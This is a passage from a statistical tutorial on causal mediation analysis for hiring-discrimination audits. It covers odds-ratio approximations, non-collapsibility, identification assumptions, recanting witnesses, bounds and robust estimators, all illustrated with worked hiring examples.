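1. When an outcome is rare, its odds are almost equal to its probability. The probability is therefore roughly the exponential of the right-hand side of the outcome model.
2. To get P[Y(a, M(a′)) = 1], average that exponential over the mediator values people would have in group a′. For a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(tM) is exp(tμ + ½t²σ²). Here t is θ₂ + θ₃a.
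3. Divide one of these probabilities by another. The terms they share cancel, including θ₀, and the formulas above remain.

Suppose an employer with very few vacancies gives applicants a test, with scores measured in standard deviations, so σ² = 1. There are no confounders. Group 0 averages 0 and group 1 averages half a standard deviation lower, so β₀ = 0 and β₁ = −0.5. In the outcome model, θ₁ = −0.3, θ₂ = 0.6 and θ₃ = −0.1, so the employer penalizes group 1 and gives it less credit for a good score. The direct odds ratio is exp(−0.3 − 0.06 + 0.005) = 0.70, the indirect odds ratio is exp(−0.5 × 0.5) = 0.78, and the total odds ratio is 0.55.

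If θ₃ were 0, the formulas would simplify to exp(θ₁) and exp(β₁θ₂). The second uses the traditional "product method", which multiplies the attribute's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome.

VanderWeele mentions 10% as a common cutoff for treating an outcome as rare. Cheng, Spiegelman and Li (2021), in *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion*, found in simulations that the approximation worked well when fewer than 5% of people had the outcome, but could be badly biased when the outcome was common. Hiring rates of 22% and 38% are above both cutoffs.

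Doretti and colleagues point out that the approximation requires the outcome to be rare at every combination of attribute and mediator, not just overall. Imagine an employer that hires 80% of qualified applicants and 1% of the rest, regardless of group. If 5% of group 0 and 2% of group 1 are qualified, it hires 4.95% of group 0 and 2.58% of group 1. The exact indirect odds ratio is 0.51, but Valeri and VanderWeele's formula, which extends the approximation to mediators with two values, gives 0.43. The formula treats a qualified applicant's odds of being hired, which are 4, as if they were a probability, and so gives qualifications far too much weight.

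This pattern is likely in hiring, because in a good selection process few people get the job but the best-qualified usually do. Caubet and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the approximate methods got worse as the outcome became more common in even one subgroup.

### Non-collapsibility

Odds ratios have another peculiarity that makes them awkward for mediation. A measure is collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give an invented drug trial in which 25% of the participants are men:

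| | Risk on placebo | Risk on the drug | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Everyone | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 2.83 |

The drug triples the odds for both men and women but multiplies them by only 2.83 for the whole population, even though any weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3. Confounding doesn't explain the difference, because the trial assigned the drug at random. *Making apples from oranges* notes that the same discrepancy occurs in a perfectly run trial of any size whenever the extra variable, here sex, is associated with the outcome.

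Differences and ratios of probabilities don't have this problem. The difference for the whole population is the average of the subgroup differences, weighted by subgroup size. For the ratio, Huitfeldt and colleagues show that the weights have to be each subgroup's share of the people who would have had the outcome at baseline. In the trial, men who would have had the outcome on placebo make up 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 of all participants, and women 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted average of the subgroup ratios is then 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.8, which equals the ratio for the whole population, 0.5625 / 0.3125.

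In a mediation analysis, the subgroups are people with different values of the mediator. Suppose a new employer halves the odds of hiring for everyone in group 1, so that it hires 50% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants from group 0, but 33.3% and 11.1% from group 1. If both groups had group 0's qualifications, the hiring rates would be 38% and 24.4%, and the direct odds ratio would be 0.53. A logistic regression with group and qualification as predictors would give an odds ratio of 0.50, which is correct among qualified applicants and among unqualified applicants, but not for all applicants together.

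That discrepancy undermines a common shortcut, the difference method, in which the analyst fits a regression with and without the mediator and attributes the change in the attribute's coefficient to mediation. For the employer that halves the odds, the odds ratio is 0.41 without qualifications and 0.50 with them, so the method gives an indirect odds ratio of 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82, whereas the true value is 0.77. Adding the mediator removes the mediated part of the coefficient, which moves it toward zero, but non-collapsibility moves it away from zero. VanderWeele warns that these shifts can offset each other so that mediation seems absent, and that the method generally understates the indirect effect.

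The error can be large in real data. Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis*, studied 360 Dutch adults in their thirties to see whether heart rate mediates the association between body fat and the elasticity of an artery in the neck. They split both heart rate and elasticity at the median, so that each had two values. Let a be the coefficient of body fat in the model for heart rate, b the coefficient of heart rate in the model for elasticity, and c′ and c the coefficients of body fat with and without heart rate in the model. With linear regression, three formulas for the share mediated would agree. With logistic regression they gave:

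| Formula | Share mediated by heart rate |
|---|---|
| ab / (ab + c′) | 25% |
| ab / c | 32% |
| 1 − c′ / c | 6% |
| Counterfactual method | 7% |

Non-collapsibility is only part of the explanation. The coefficient a was 0.11 on the log-odds scale, which near the median changes the chance of a high heart rate by less than 3 percentage points. Multiplying 0.11 by b as if it were a change in heart rate itself makes the indirect effect about four times too large. The counterfactual method used the change in probability instead.

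### Kaufman's criticism

The epidemiologist Jay Kaufman wrote a skeptical commentary on VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's formulas, *Decomposing with a Lot of Supposing* (2010). He objected that the odds ratio is a poor measure of causal effects and makes it much harder to judge whether there is confounding and whether an effect is the same for everyone. Analysts often check for confounding by adding a variable and seeing whether the estimate changes, but an odds ratio can change without any confounding because it is non-collapsible.

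Part of the dispute concerns case-control studies, in which researchers compare people who have the outcome with a sample of people who don't. An auditor might use this design to save time. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the employer in the running example, and the auditor reads the files of everyone hired (380 from one group and 220 from the other) but only one in ten of those rejected (62 and 78). The hiring rates in the sample are 86% and 74%, and their ratio of 0.86 is meaningless. The odds ratio is still (220 / 78) / (380 / 62) = 0.46, because sampling reduces both groups' rejections by the same factor.

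Kaufman answers that researchers in a well-designed study know the sampling fraction, so they don't need the odds ratio. The auditor can count each rejected file ten times and recover the true rates. This argument is more persuasive for mediation than for total effects, because the sampling also distorts the mediator's distribution. The files overrepresent people who were hired, so 75% of group 0 are qualified in the sample instead of 60%. The auditor needs the sampling fraction or a rare outcome even to split the odds ratio correctly into pathway effects.

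The auditor can avoid this problem by drawing the comparison sample from everyone at the start, including people who later have the outcome. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, explains that the odds ratio then estimates the ratio of probabilities. If the auditor compares the people hired with one in ten of all applicants, 100 from each group, the result is (220 / 100) / (380 / 100) = 0.58. The auditor can also use that sample to estimate what share of each group is qualified, and so split the ratio by pathway.

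Kaufman objected more broadly that natural effects rest on assumptions so demanding that observational studies could rarely estimate them. Changing the scale doesn't make those assumptions easier to meet. Kaufman (2004) had also argued that a reliable split requires differences rather than ratios, and a population in which attribute and mediator interact for no one. Averages can't confirm that no one has such an interaction. The employer in the running example takes 10 points off both qualified and unqualified applicants, but one tenth of applicants might lose the job only if qualified and another tenth only if unqualified. Each of these people has an interaction, but the interactions cancel in the averages.

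This objection is strong against an auditor who claims to know which applicants lost a job because of unequal treatment, but weaker against one who claims that the average hiring rate would fall from 0.38 to 0.28 if only treatment changed. The claim about the average is well defined even if individuals have interactions.

### Exact formulas

The rare-outcome approximation is no longer necessary. For a mediator with two values, Caubet and colleagues give the exact probability under the same kind of regression models. Let expit(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), which converts log odds into a probability. Without confounders,

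P[Y(a, M(a′)) = 1] = expit(θ₀ + θ₁a + θ₂ + θ₃a) × q + expit(θ₀ + θ₁a) × (1 − q),

where q = expit(β₀ + β₁a′) is the share with the mediator in group a′. This is the same weighted average as before: with a = 1 and a′ = 0 it is 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.28. The analyst then forms whatever ratio is wanted. A continuous mediator requires an integral in place of the two-term sum, which a computer has to evaluate numerically.

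The exact calculation requires the intercept θ₀, which cancels out of the approximation. In a case-control study, sampling distorts the intercept, so the analyst must know how common the outcome is in the population and weight both regressions accordingly.

Doretti and colleagues break the exact odds ratios into parts. The direct odds ratio is the odds ratio among people without the mediator, multiplied by a correction. In the hiring example, the odds ratio among unqualified applicants is 0.111 / 0.25 = 0.444. If the employer treats everyone as group 1, the odds for applicants with group 0's mix of qualifications are 3.5 times those of an unqualified applicant. If it treats everyone as group 0, they are 2.45 times as high. The correction is therefore 3.5 / 2.45, and the direct odds ratio is 0.444 × 3.5 / 2.45 = 0.63.

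Leaving the interaction term out of a logistic regression does not generally make the two orders agree. For the employer that halves everyone's odds, θ₃ is zero, yet the direct odds ratio is 0.528 with group 0's qualifications and 0.531 with group 1's. This gap is trivial, but an auditor can't assume it always will be.

Another option for common outcomes is to model the logarithm of the probability instead of the log odds. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's formulas then give ratios of probabilities and don't require a rare outcome. Valeri and VanderWeele caution that such a model may fail to converge. One reason is that its equation allows predicted probabilities above 1.

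### Choosing and reporting a scale

For most hiring audits, ratios of hiring rates are a better choice than odds ratios. They are comparable with the impact ratio that employers already report, they are collapsible, and people tend to misread odds ratios as ratios of rates. Differences in hiring rates are still the right measure for counting people, such as the 100 fewer hires per 1,000 applicants that result from unequal treatment. An auditor should choose the main scale before seeing the results, because the share explained can be 31% or 44% depending on the scale, and an auditor who chooses later could pick the figure the client prefers.

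The order should depend on the question, as it does for differences. The legal test keeps group 1's actual qualifications, so the direct ratio to use is 0.688. A policymaker who wants to know what gap would remain under equal treatment needs the indirect ratio of 0.842. The pair 0.737 and 0.786, the default in much of the literature, fits neither question. An audit with no particular question should report both orders.

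The analyst also has to choose how to handle confounders. Valeri and VanderWeele's software reports effects for a person with average values of every confounder, who may not resemble any applicant. To get a ratio for the whole applicant pool, it is safer to average each counterfactual rate over the confounders before dividing. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that this procedure is valid for any measure, including the odds ratio.

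Whatever the headline number, the audit should report the rates behind it, including both counterfactual ones, along with which group is in the numerator and whether the outcome is hiring or rejection. For the running example, it could report: "The employer would hire 38% of applicants if all belonged to group 0 and 22% if all belonged to group 1. It would hire 28% if it treated them as group 1 but they had group 0's qualifications, and 32% in the reverse case." A reader can calculate every difference, ratio and odds ratio from those four rates, in either order.

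## Checking whether the data can answer the question

Two of those four rates, 0.28 and 0.32, describe situations that never happened. The auditor calculated 0.28 by combining group 1's hiring rates with group 0's qualified share, which is valid only under certain assumptions. An effect is identifiable if those assumptions allow an analyst to compute it from observable data. Collecting more applications doesn't make an effect identifiable.

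### Four assumptions

*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) lists four assumptions that are enough to identify natural direct and indirect effects. Below, X is the attribute, Z the recorded confounders, M the mediator and Y the outcome. Y(a, m) is what the outcome would be if X were a and M were m. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with".

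Consistency links what would have happened to what did happen:

if X = a, then M = M(a); if also M = m, then Y = Y(a, m).

It fails when one recorded value covers things that the employer treats differently. Suppose "qualified" means either a degree or a vocational certificate, and the employer hires 60% of group 1 applicants with degrees but 20% of those with certificates. Half of group 1's qualified applicants have degrees and half have certificates, so the employer hires 40% of them overall, as before. But if 90% of group 0's qualified applicants have degrees, giving group 1's qualified applicants the same mix of credentials would raise their hiring rate to 0.56. The nested rate would then be 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.376, and the direct effect would shrink from −0.10 to almost zero. Recording the two credentials separately solves the problem.

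Positivity requires every relevant combination to occur:

P(X = a | Z = z) > 0 and P(M = m | X = a, Z = z) > 0.

Suppose a licensing school used to refuse members of group 1, so none of them over 50 is qualified. Nobody can then observe how the employer treats older, qualified members of group 1. A regression would still produce a figure by extrapolating from younger applicants. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly weaker condition for the mediator. For the rate of 0.28, it is enough that, among people with the same confounder values, every qualification level found in group 0 also occurs in group 1.

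The third assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding of the attribute, the mediator or the outcome:

{Y(a, m), M(a)} ⊥ X | Z and Y(a, m) ⊥ M | X = a, Z.

The first half fails if group 1 is younger, age affects hiring, and the auditor has no record of age. The second half fails if something unrecorded affects both qualification and hiring. Suppose half of each group has family connections, and the employer hires 50% of people with connections and 10% of everyone else, ignoring both group and qualifications. Connections also help people become qualified:

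| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share qualified, with connections | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Share qualified, without connections | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Observed hiring rate among the qualified | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Observed hiring rate among the unqualified | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Overall hiring rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The true direct and indirect effects are both zero. An auditor who doesn't know about the connections would calculate a nested rate of 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.35. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the employer favors group 1 by 5 percentage points and that weaker qualifications lower the group's rate by 5 points. Group 1 applicants at each qualification level are more likely to have connections, so the employer appears to favor them. Randomly assigning group membership would not prevent this, because the confounding is between the mediator and the outcome.

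### The assumption that no experiment can test

The fourth assumption is cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) | Z, for a ≠ a′.

In the hiring example, the assumption means that whether a person would be qualified as a member of group 0 carries no information about how the employer would treat that person as a member of group 1. No experiment can give one person both group memberships, so nobody can check this directly. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the assumption "fundamentally metaphysical".

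It can fail even if the other three assumptions hold. Suppose half of each group is assertive. Teachers reward assertiveness in group 0, where 80% of assertive people and 40% of the others become qualified, but ignore it in group 1. The employer ignores it in group 0 but dislikes it in group 1, hiring 20% of the assertive qualified applicants and 60% of the others. Within each group, assertiveness affects either qualification or hiring but never both, so it confounds nothing. All the observed rates are the same as in the running example. Yet the true nested rate is

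0.5 × (0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10) = 0.24,

not 0.28. The people most likely to be qualified as members of group 0 are those whom the employer would treat worst as members of group 1. The direct ratio is 0.63 instead of 0.74. An auditor who recorded assertiveness and adjusted for it would get the right answer, but nothing in the data suggests doing so. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, also give a practical example in which the assumption fails although the attribute affects no confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

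Many analysts assume cross-world independence without stating it. In Pearl's structural models, each variable depends on its causes in the graph and on background factors that are independent of those for other variables, so cross-world independence follows. Robins's weaker model restricts only what happens under one setting of the attribute at a time, so it doesn't imply the assumption.

Without it, the hiring data are consistent with a wide range of answers. The 40% of people whom the employer would hire as qualified members of group 1 might all be among the 60% who would be qualified as members of group 0, or none of them might be. The same reasoning applies to the 10% whom it would hire as unqualified members of group 1. The nested rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.50, and the direct ratio anywhere from 0 to 1.32. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues,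 2025) shows that an earlier formula by Robins and Richardson gives valid bounds of this kind, but not always the tightest possible ones.

An auditor can sometimes avoid the assumption with a different experiment. If an employer decides from written applications alone, the auditor can take real applications from group 0 and change only the names and other signs of group membership. The share of these applications that succeeds is the nested rate. The experiment changes only the component of the attribute that the employer sees. Effects defined by such components are called separable effects. Breum and colleagues note that a trial that sets the components separately could in principle verify the assumptions behind these effects.

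### The mediation formula

The four assumptions together allow an analyst to replace counterfactuals with observable rates. Start by averaging over the values that the mediator could take:

E[Y(a, M(a′)) | Z = z] = Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m, Z = z] × P(M(a′) = m | Z = z).

1. By cross-world independence, M(a′) = m makes no difference to the first factor, which becomes E[Y(a, m) | Z = z].
2. With no unmeasured confounding, this average is the same among people who actually have X = a and M = m. The factor becomes E[Y(a, m) | X = a, M = m, Z = z].
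3. By consistency, Y(a, m) is the observed outcome for these people, so the factor is E[Y | X = a, M = m, Z = z].
4. The same reasoning turns the second factor into P(M = m | X = a′, Z = z).

Positivity ensures that all these groups of people exist. Averaging over the confounders gives the mediation formula:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_z Σ_m E[Y | X = a, M = m, Z = z] × P(M = m | X = a′, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

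With a = 1, a′ = 0 and no confounders, this is the calculation that gave 0.28.

An auditor who rejects step 1 can keep the number but must interpret it as Jackson and VanderWeele do, as the result of equalizing qualifications at random. But Nabi and Benkeser point out that the result may then not describe how the attribute works, and that few people would ever carry out such a random intervention.

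Even with all four assumptions, the formula gives only averages, so it doesn't show how many applicants would lose a job because of unequal treatment. When the hiring rate falls from 0.38 to 0.28, at least 10% of applicants lose a job they would otherwise have got. The share could be as high as 38%, because the employer might reject everyone in the original 38% and hire a different 28%. Yan and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for each pathway and tighten them using recorded characteristics such as age.

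### Several mediators

With several mediators, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's causes. The analyst enters the active value of the attribute in a factor if the arrow from the attribute to that variable belongs to a chosen path, and the baseline value otherwise. The result is the edge g-formula. For the path group → rating → hired, with M for qualification and W for the interview rating, Nabi and Shpitser give

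Σ_{z,m,w} E[Y | X = a′, W = w, M = m, Z = z] × P(W = w | X = a, M = m, Z = z) × P(M = m | X = a′, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

Only the rating factor contains a. For the employer that interviews its applicants, the formula gives the same hiring rate as before, 0.32.

The graph must not contain loops. Mhasawade and Chunara (2021), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, extend path-specific effects to neighborhood characteristics that influence people's own attributes. They exclude average neighborhood income because each resident's income is part of that average, so the arrows would run both ways.

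According to *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017), an effect is always identifiable in Pearl's model if it assigns each arrow a single value of the attribute. The effects along some paths require two values for the same arrow, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

### The recanting witness

Suppose the employer wants to know how much of the gap passes through its interviews. In the earlier example, qualifications affected hiring only through the rating. If the hiring managers also look at qualifications themselves, the data may not be able to answer the question. The smallest graph with this problem has four variables and four arrows:

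```
group → qualified → rating → hired
            │                  ↑
            └──────────────────┘
```

To isolate the path group → qualified → rating → hired, the interviewers must respond to the qualification a person would have as a member of group 1, while the managers respond to the qualification the same person would have as a member of group 0. This requires two group values for the arrow from group to qualified, but the edge g-formula assigns only one value to each arrow.

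For example, suppose 75% of qualified and 25% of unqualified applicants get a strong rating. The employer hires 80% of those who are qualified and have a strong rating, and nobody else. The qualified shares are still 0.6 and 0.4, so the hiring rates are 0.36 and 0.24. The effect through the interview depends on how many people would be qualified in both groups, which the data don't show:

| | Case A | Case B |
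|---|---|---|
| Qualified in either group | 40% | 0% |
| Qualified only as group 0 | 20% | 60% |
| Qualified only as group 1 | 0% | 40% |
| Qualified in neither | 40% | 0% |
| Hiring rate after the change along the path | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Effect through the interview | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| Ratio | 0.78 | 0.33 |

In case A, the calculation is 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.28. In case B, everyone who is qualified as group 0 would be unqualified as group 1, so it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.12. Both cases produce identical hiring records, and neither has hidden confounding. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) states more generally that whenever this problem arises, two models can share a graph and agree on all observational and experimental data, yet disagree on the effect.

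A variable like "qualified" in this graph is called a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, in Pearl's model without hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains. Zhang and colleagues check for one by listing the variables that the attribute affects directly. Any variable on the list that begins both a chosen path and an unchosen path is a recanting witness. The direct effect always passes this check, because the direct path has no intermediate variable.

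### Repairing the graph or keeping the question

Zhang and colleagues deal with a recanting witness by deleting arrows into the decision until the effect becomes identifiable. If the interview rating is the unjustified variable in the example, they would delete the arrow from rating to hired. They proposed this for people who can't accurately measure the discrimination in a dataset but still want to remove it before training a model on the data.

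Nabi and Shpitser object that this amounts to "redefining success". If the original graph represents what the analyst believes, conclusions from an altered graph don't apply to the real world. This objection is decisive for an audit because the employer still uses the ratings, so an effect of zero in the altered graph is not evidence about the applicants it rejected. The objection is weaker for someone designing a new decision rule. A rule that ignores the rating does remove the path, although it also discards any useful information in the rating.

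Nabi and Shpitser suggest three alternatives. The first is to measure the missing variable or find good proxies for it. This works if the obstacle is a hidden confounder, such as family connections, but not in the four-variable graph, where the auditor has already recorded every variable. Proxies can also help with a different path when the recanting witness is missing from the data. In *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) show how to estimate an effect such as group → rating → hired without a record of qualifications. The method needs two proxies, for example a school grade that the employer never sees and the score on an anonymously marked test. Among people with the same qualifications, the grade must be unrelated to the rating and the hiring decision, and the score must be unrelated to group, grade and rating. The proxies must also be detailed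 enough to distinguish every level of qualification.

The second alternative is to use a wider set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable. In the four-variable graph, the two paths through qualification have a combined effect of −0.12. Nabi and Shpitser warn that the combined effect bounds the effect of interest only if all the paths' effects have the same sign. The signs differ in case B, where the interview path contributes −0.24 and the other path +0.12, so the combined effect is half the size of the effect the employer asked about.

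The third is to report bounds. Cases A and B are the two extremes, so the ratio for the interview path is between 0.33 and 0.78. This range is useful because even its upper end is below 0.80. If the auditor can also argue that belonging to group 1 never helps anyone become qualified, only case A remains and the ratio is 0.78. *PC-Fairness* computes the tightest possible bounds by searching all causal models that reproduce the data, then classifies the result as fair, unfair or impossible to determine. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, the range from −0.24 to −0.08 counts as unfair.

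A newer option is to estimate a similar effect that is identifiable. "Recanting twin" effects replace one of the two conflicting values with a random draw, as if the managers saw the qualifications of a randomly chosen member of group 0 instead of the applicant's own. In the example, these effects are −0.048 for the interview path and −0.072 for the path that bypasses the interview. The natural effects in case A are −0.08 and −0.04, so the substitutes reverse the ranking of the two paths, and an employer that relied on them might fix the wrong part of its process.

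Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that such reversals are common in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. They simulated 320 settings in four scenarios. The ranking of paths differed between the two kinds of effect in 15% to 56% of cases, and the sign differed in 5% to 43%. The two kinds are equal in a linear model where the witness and the later mediator don't interact. In the employer example, they interact strongly because the employer hires only people who have both qualifications and a strong rating.

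### Bounds for COMPAS scores

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, applied bounds to COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. Their method has four steps:

1. An algorithm infers from the data which causal graphs are possible, allowing for hidden common causes. The researchers then discard graphs that contradict what they know.
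2. They give each hidden cause a finite number of states. For a linked cluster of four yes-or-no variables, 17 states (2⁴ + 1) are enough to represent any distribution of the data together with any value of the effect.
3. They draw 4,000 complete models that fit the data and compute the effect in each.
4. They report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The outcome is a risk score above 5 on a scale from 1 to 10:

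| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American vs. all others | Spurious | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.042 |
| Over 30 vs. under 30 | Direct | −0.235 to 0.001 | 0.236 |
| Male vs. female | Indirect | −0.058 to 0.174 | 0.232 |

The narrow interval for race doesn't show that the data can separate pathways, because the graph that Rho and colleagues settled on has no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the entire raw gap of 0.254 is spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim treat prior offenses and the degree of the charge as mediators in the same data, and with their graph race could have both direct and indirect effects. Where Rho and colleagues did have to separate pathways, the intervals were more than 20 percentage points wide and included zero.

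More data would narrow these intervals only partly, because some of the width comes from the hidden causes. The intervals also leave out 5% of the sampled models and depend on how the method samples hidden causes, so they are not worst-case bounds. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

### Sensitivity to hidden confounding

A sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how strong hidden confounding can be. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) sets this limit with a parameter Γ (gamma) of at least 1. Among people with the same recorded confounders, a hidden characteristic can be at most Γ times as common in one group as in the other. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding.

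Suppose the two groups in the running example are equally large, and something unrecorded is related to group and affects qualification but not hiring. With Γ = 1.5, the qualified share if everyone belonged to group 0 could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.67, instead of exactly 0.6. If everyone belonged to group 1, it could be from 0.33 to 0.50. The pathway ratios become:

| | No hidden confounding | Γ = 1.5 |
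|---|---|---|
| Direct ratio | 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Indirect ratio | 0.79 | 0.67 to 1.00 |

The finding of unequal treatment hardly changes, but the effect through qualifications could be zero. An auditor could responsibly report the direct ratio here and withhold the indirect one.

Schröder and colleagues also trained neural networks to make predictions whose worst-case effects stay close to zero. In simulated data with hidden confounding, the indirect effect was between −0.25 and −0.14 for an ordinary network and between −0.02 and −0.01 for theirs. They then used data from a US survey of inmates to predict prison sentences for drug offenders. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while theirs predicted similar sentences for both. The true effects in the survey are unknown, so only the simulation tests whether the bounds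 are correct.

In an audit, someone has to judge what value of Γ is plausible, because the data can't determine it. The framework covers hidden links between the attribute and each of the other variables, but not between the mediator and the outcome, so it would miss the family connections that produced two false findings above.

### When to refuse to report a path ratio

An auditor should not report a single ratio for a path if any of the following is true:

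1. One value of the mediator covers things that the employer treats differently, and the records can't separate them.
2. Some mediator values occur in one group but never among similar people in the other. The auditor may still be able to report a ratio for the applicants who do have counterparts, provided the audit says whom it leaves out.
3. There is a likely cause of both the mediator and the outcome that the records lack, and neither proxies nor a sensitivity analysis can account for it.
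4. The path has a recanting witness. The auditor should report bounds, or a combined ratio for all the paths through that variable.
5. The ratio depends on an arrow that someone deleted to make the calculation possible.
6. The bounds include 1, either because the effect isn't identifiable or because plausible hidden confounding could explain it. The auditor should report the range.
7. The rate in the denominator could be close to zero. Without cross-world independence, the nested rate of 0.28 could be as low as 0, and the indirect ratio could then be arbitrarily large.
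8. The auditor is not willing to assume cross-world independence and has no experiment that replaces it. The same number can still appear in the audit as the result of equalizing qualifications at random.

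## Estimating the ratios

In practice an auditor has a sample of applicants rather than known hiring rates. Suppose the employer's files cover 500 people from each group, and the sample happens to match the rates in the running example exactly:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 200 |
| Hired from among the qualified | 150 | 80 |
| Unqualified applicants | 200 | 300 |
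| Hired from among the unqualified | 40 | 30 |

The procedure is the same for every pathway ratio:

1. Estimate each counterfactual mean over the whole applicant pool. For the direct ratio these are E[Y(1, M(0))] and E[Y(0)].
2. Divide one by the other.
3. Compute a standard error for the logarithm of the ratio.
4. Go 1.96 standard errors up and down from the logarithm, then convert both ends back to ratios.

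The direct ratio requires averaging the rates before dividing them. This employer's ratio is 0.80 among qualified applicants and 0.50 among unqualified applicants. Averaging those two ratios, weighted by group 0's shares of qualified and unqualified applicants, would give 0.68 instead of the correct direct ratio of 0.74.

A ratio can be estimated by dividing two separate estimates or by using a correction from statistical theory that targets the ratio itself. Boughdiri, Josse and Scornet (2024), in *Quantifying Treatment Effects*, compared these approaches for total effects. The two lead to different estimators for a ratio, although they lead to the same one for a difference. They recommend simple division for ratios because it needs weaker assumptions and is equally precise in large samples.

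### Three estimators of the nested rate

The difficult part is the nested rate, E[Y(1, M(0))]. An auditor can build an estimate from three models:

- The outcome model μ(m, z) predicts the hiring rate for members of group 1 with qualification m and confounders z.
- The mediator model f(m | x, z) predicts how common each qualification is in group x.
- The group model π(x | z) predicts how likely a person with confounders z is to belong to group x.

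Nabi and Shpitser give three estimators of the direct effect, which use these models differently. They write each estimator as a difference between two means, so an auditor who wants a ratio divides the means instead of subtracting them.

**Plug-in regression** puts the outcome and mediator models into the mediation formula:

(1/n) Σᵢ η(zᵢ), where η(z) = Σ_m μ(m, z) × f(m | 0, z).

This is the familiar 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28. Both models have to be right.

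**Inverse probability weighting** uses no outcome model. It takes the actual decisions about group 1 and reweights them until the group's qualifications match group 0's:

The mean outcome under membership in group 1, with the mediator distributed as in group 0 given z, can be estimated by (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = [1 / π(1 | zᵢ)] × [f(mᵢ | 0, zᵢ) / f(mᵢ | 1, zᵢ)] for members of group 1, and wᵢ = 0 for everyone else.

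Half of the applicants belong to group 1, so 1/π is 2. A qualified member of group 1 gets a weight of 2 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 3, and an unqualified one gets 2 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 1.33. The estimate is (80 × 3 + 30 × 1.33) / 1,000 = 0.28. This estimate requires the group and mediator models to be correct.

**The multiply robust estimator** starts from the plug-in estimate and adds two corrections:

(1/n) Σᵢ { wᵢ [yᵢ − μ(mᵢ, zᵢ)] + vᵢ [μ(mᵢ, zᵢ) − η(zᵢ)] + η(zᵢ) },

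where vᵢ is 1 / π(0 | zᵢ) for members of group 0 and 0 for everyone else. The w term checks the outcome model against actual decisions about group 1. The v term checks the mediator model against the actual qualifications of group 0.

This estimator is consistent (it approaches the true value as the sample grows) if any two of the three models are right. If the outcome and mediator models are right, both corrections average to zero whatever the weights. If the group and outcome models are right, the v term corrects the error in η. If the group and mediator models are right, the terms involving μ cancel on average, leaving only the weighted outcomes.

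In the sample, deliberate mistakes have these effects on the estimated nested rate:

| Mistake | Plug-in | Weighting | Multiply robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Outcome model ignores qualifications and predicts 0.22 for everyone | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mediator model puts group 0's qualified share at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Group model puts group 1's share of applicants at 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
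| Outcome and mediator models both wrong, as above | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the faulty outcome model, the plug-in direct ratio is 0.22 / 0.38 = 0.58, which attributes the entire gap to unequal treatment. The robust estimator stays accurate with any one mistake, but not with the pair of mistakes in the last row. A hidden confounder makes all three estimators wrong, even if every model fits the data perfectly.

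The same three constructions work for longer paths, but they need different models. In the version with interviews, the employer might want to estimate the combined effect of biased ratings and biased final decisions. According to the conditions in Nabi and Benkeser (2024), *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, the plug-in needs models of hiring, ratings and qualifications, while weighting needs only the group and qualification models. An auditor who doesn't know much about how interviewers rate people might therefore prefer weighting.

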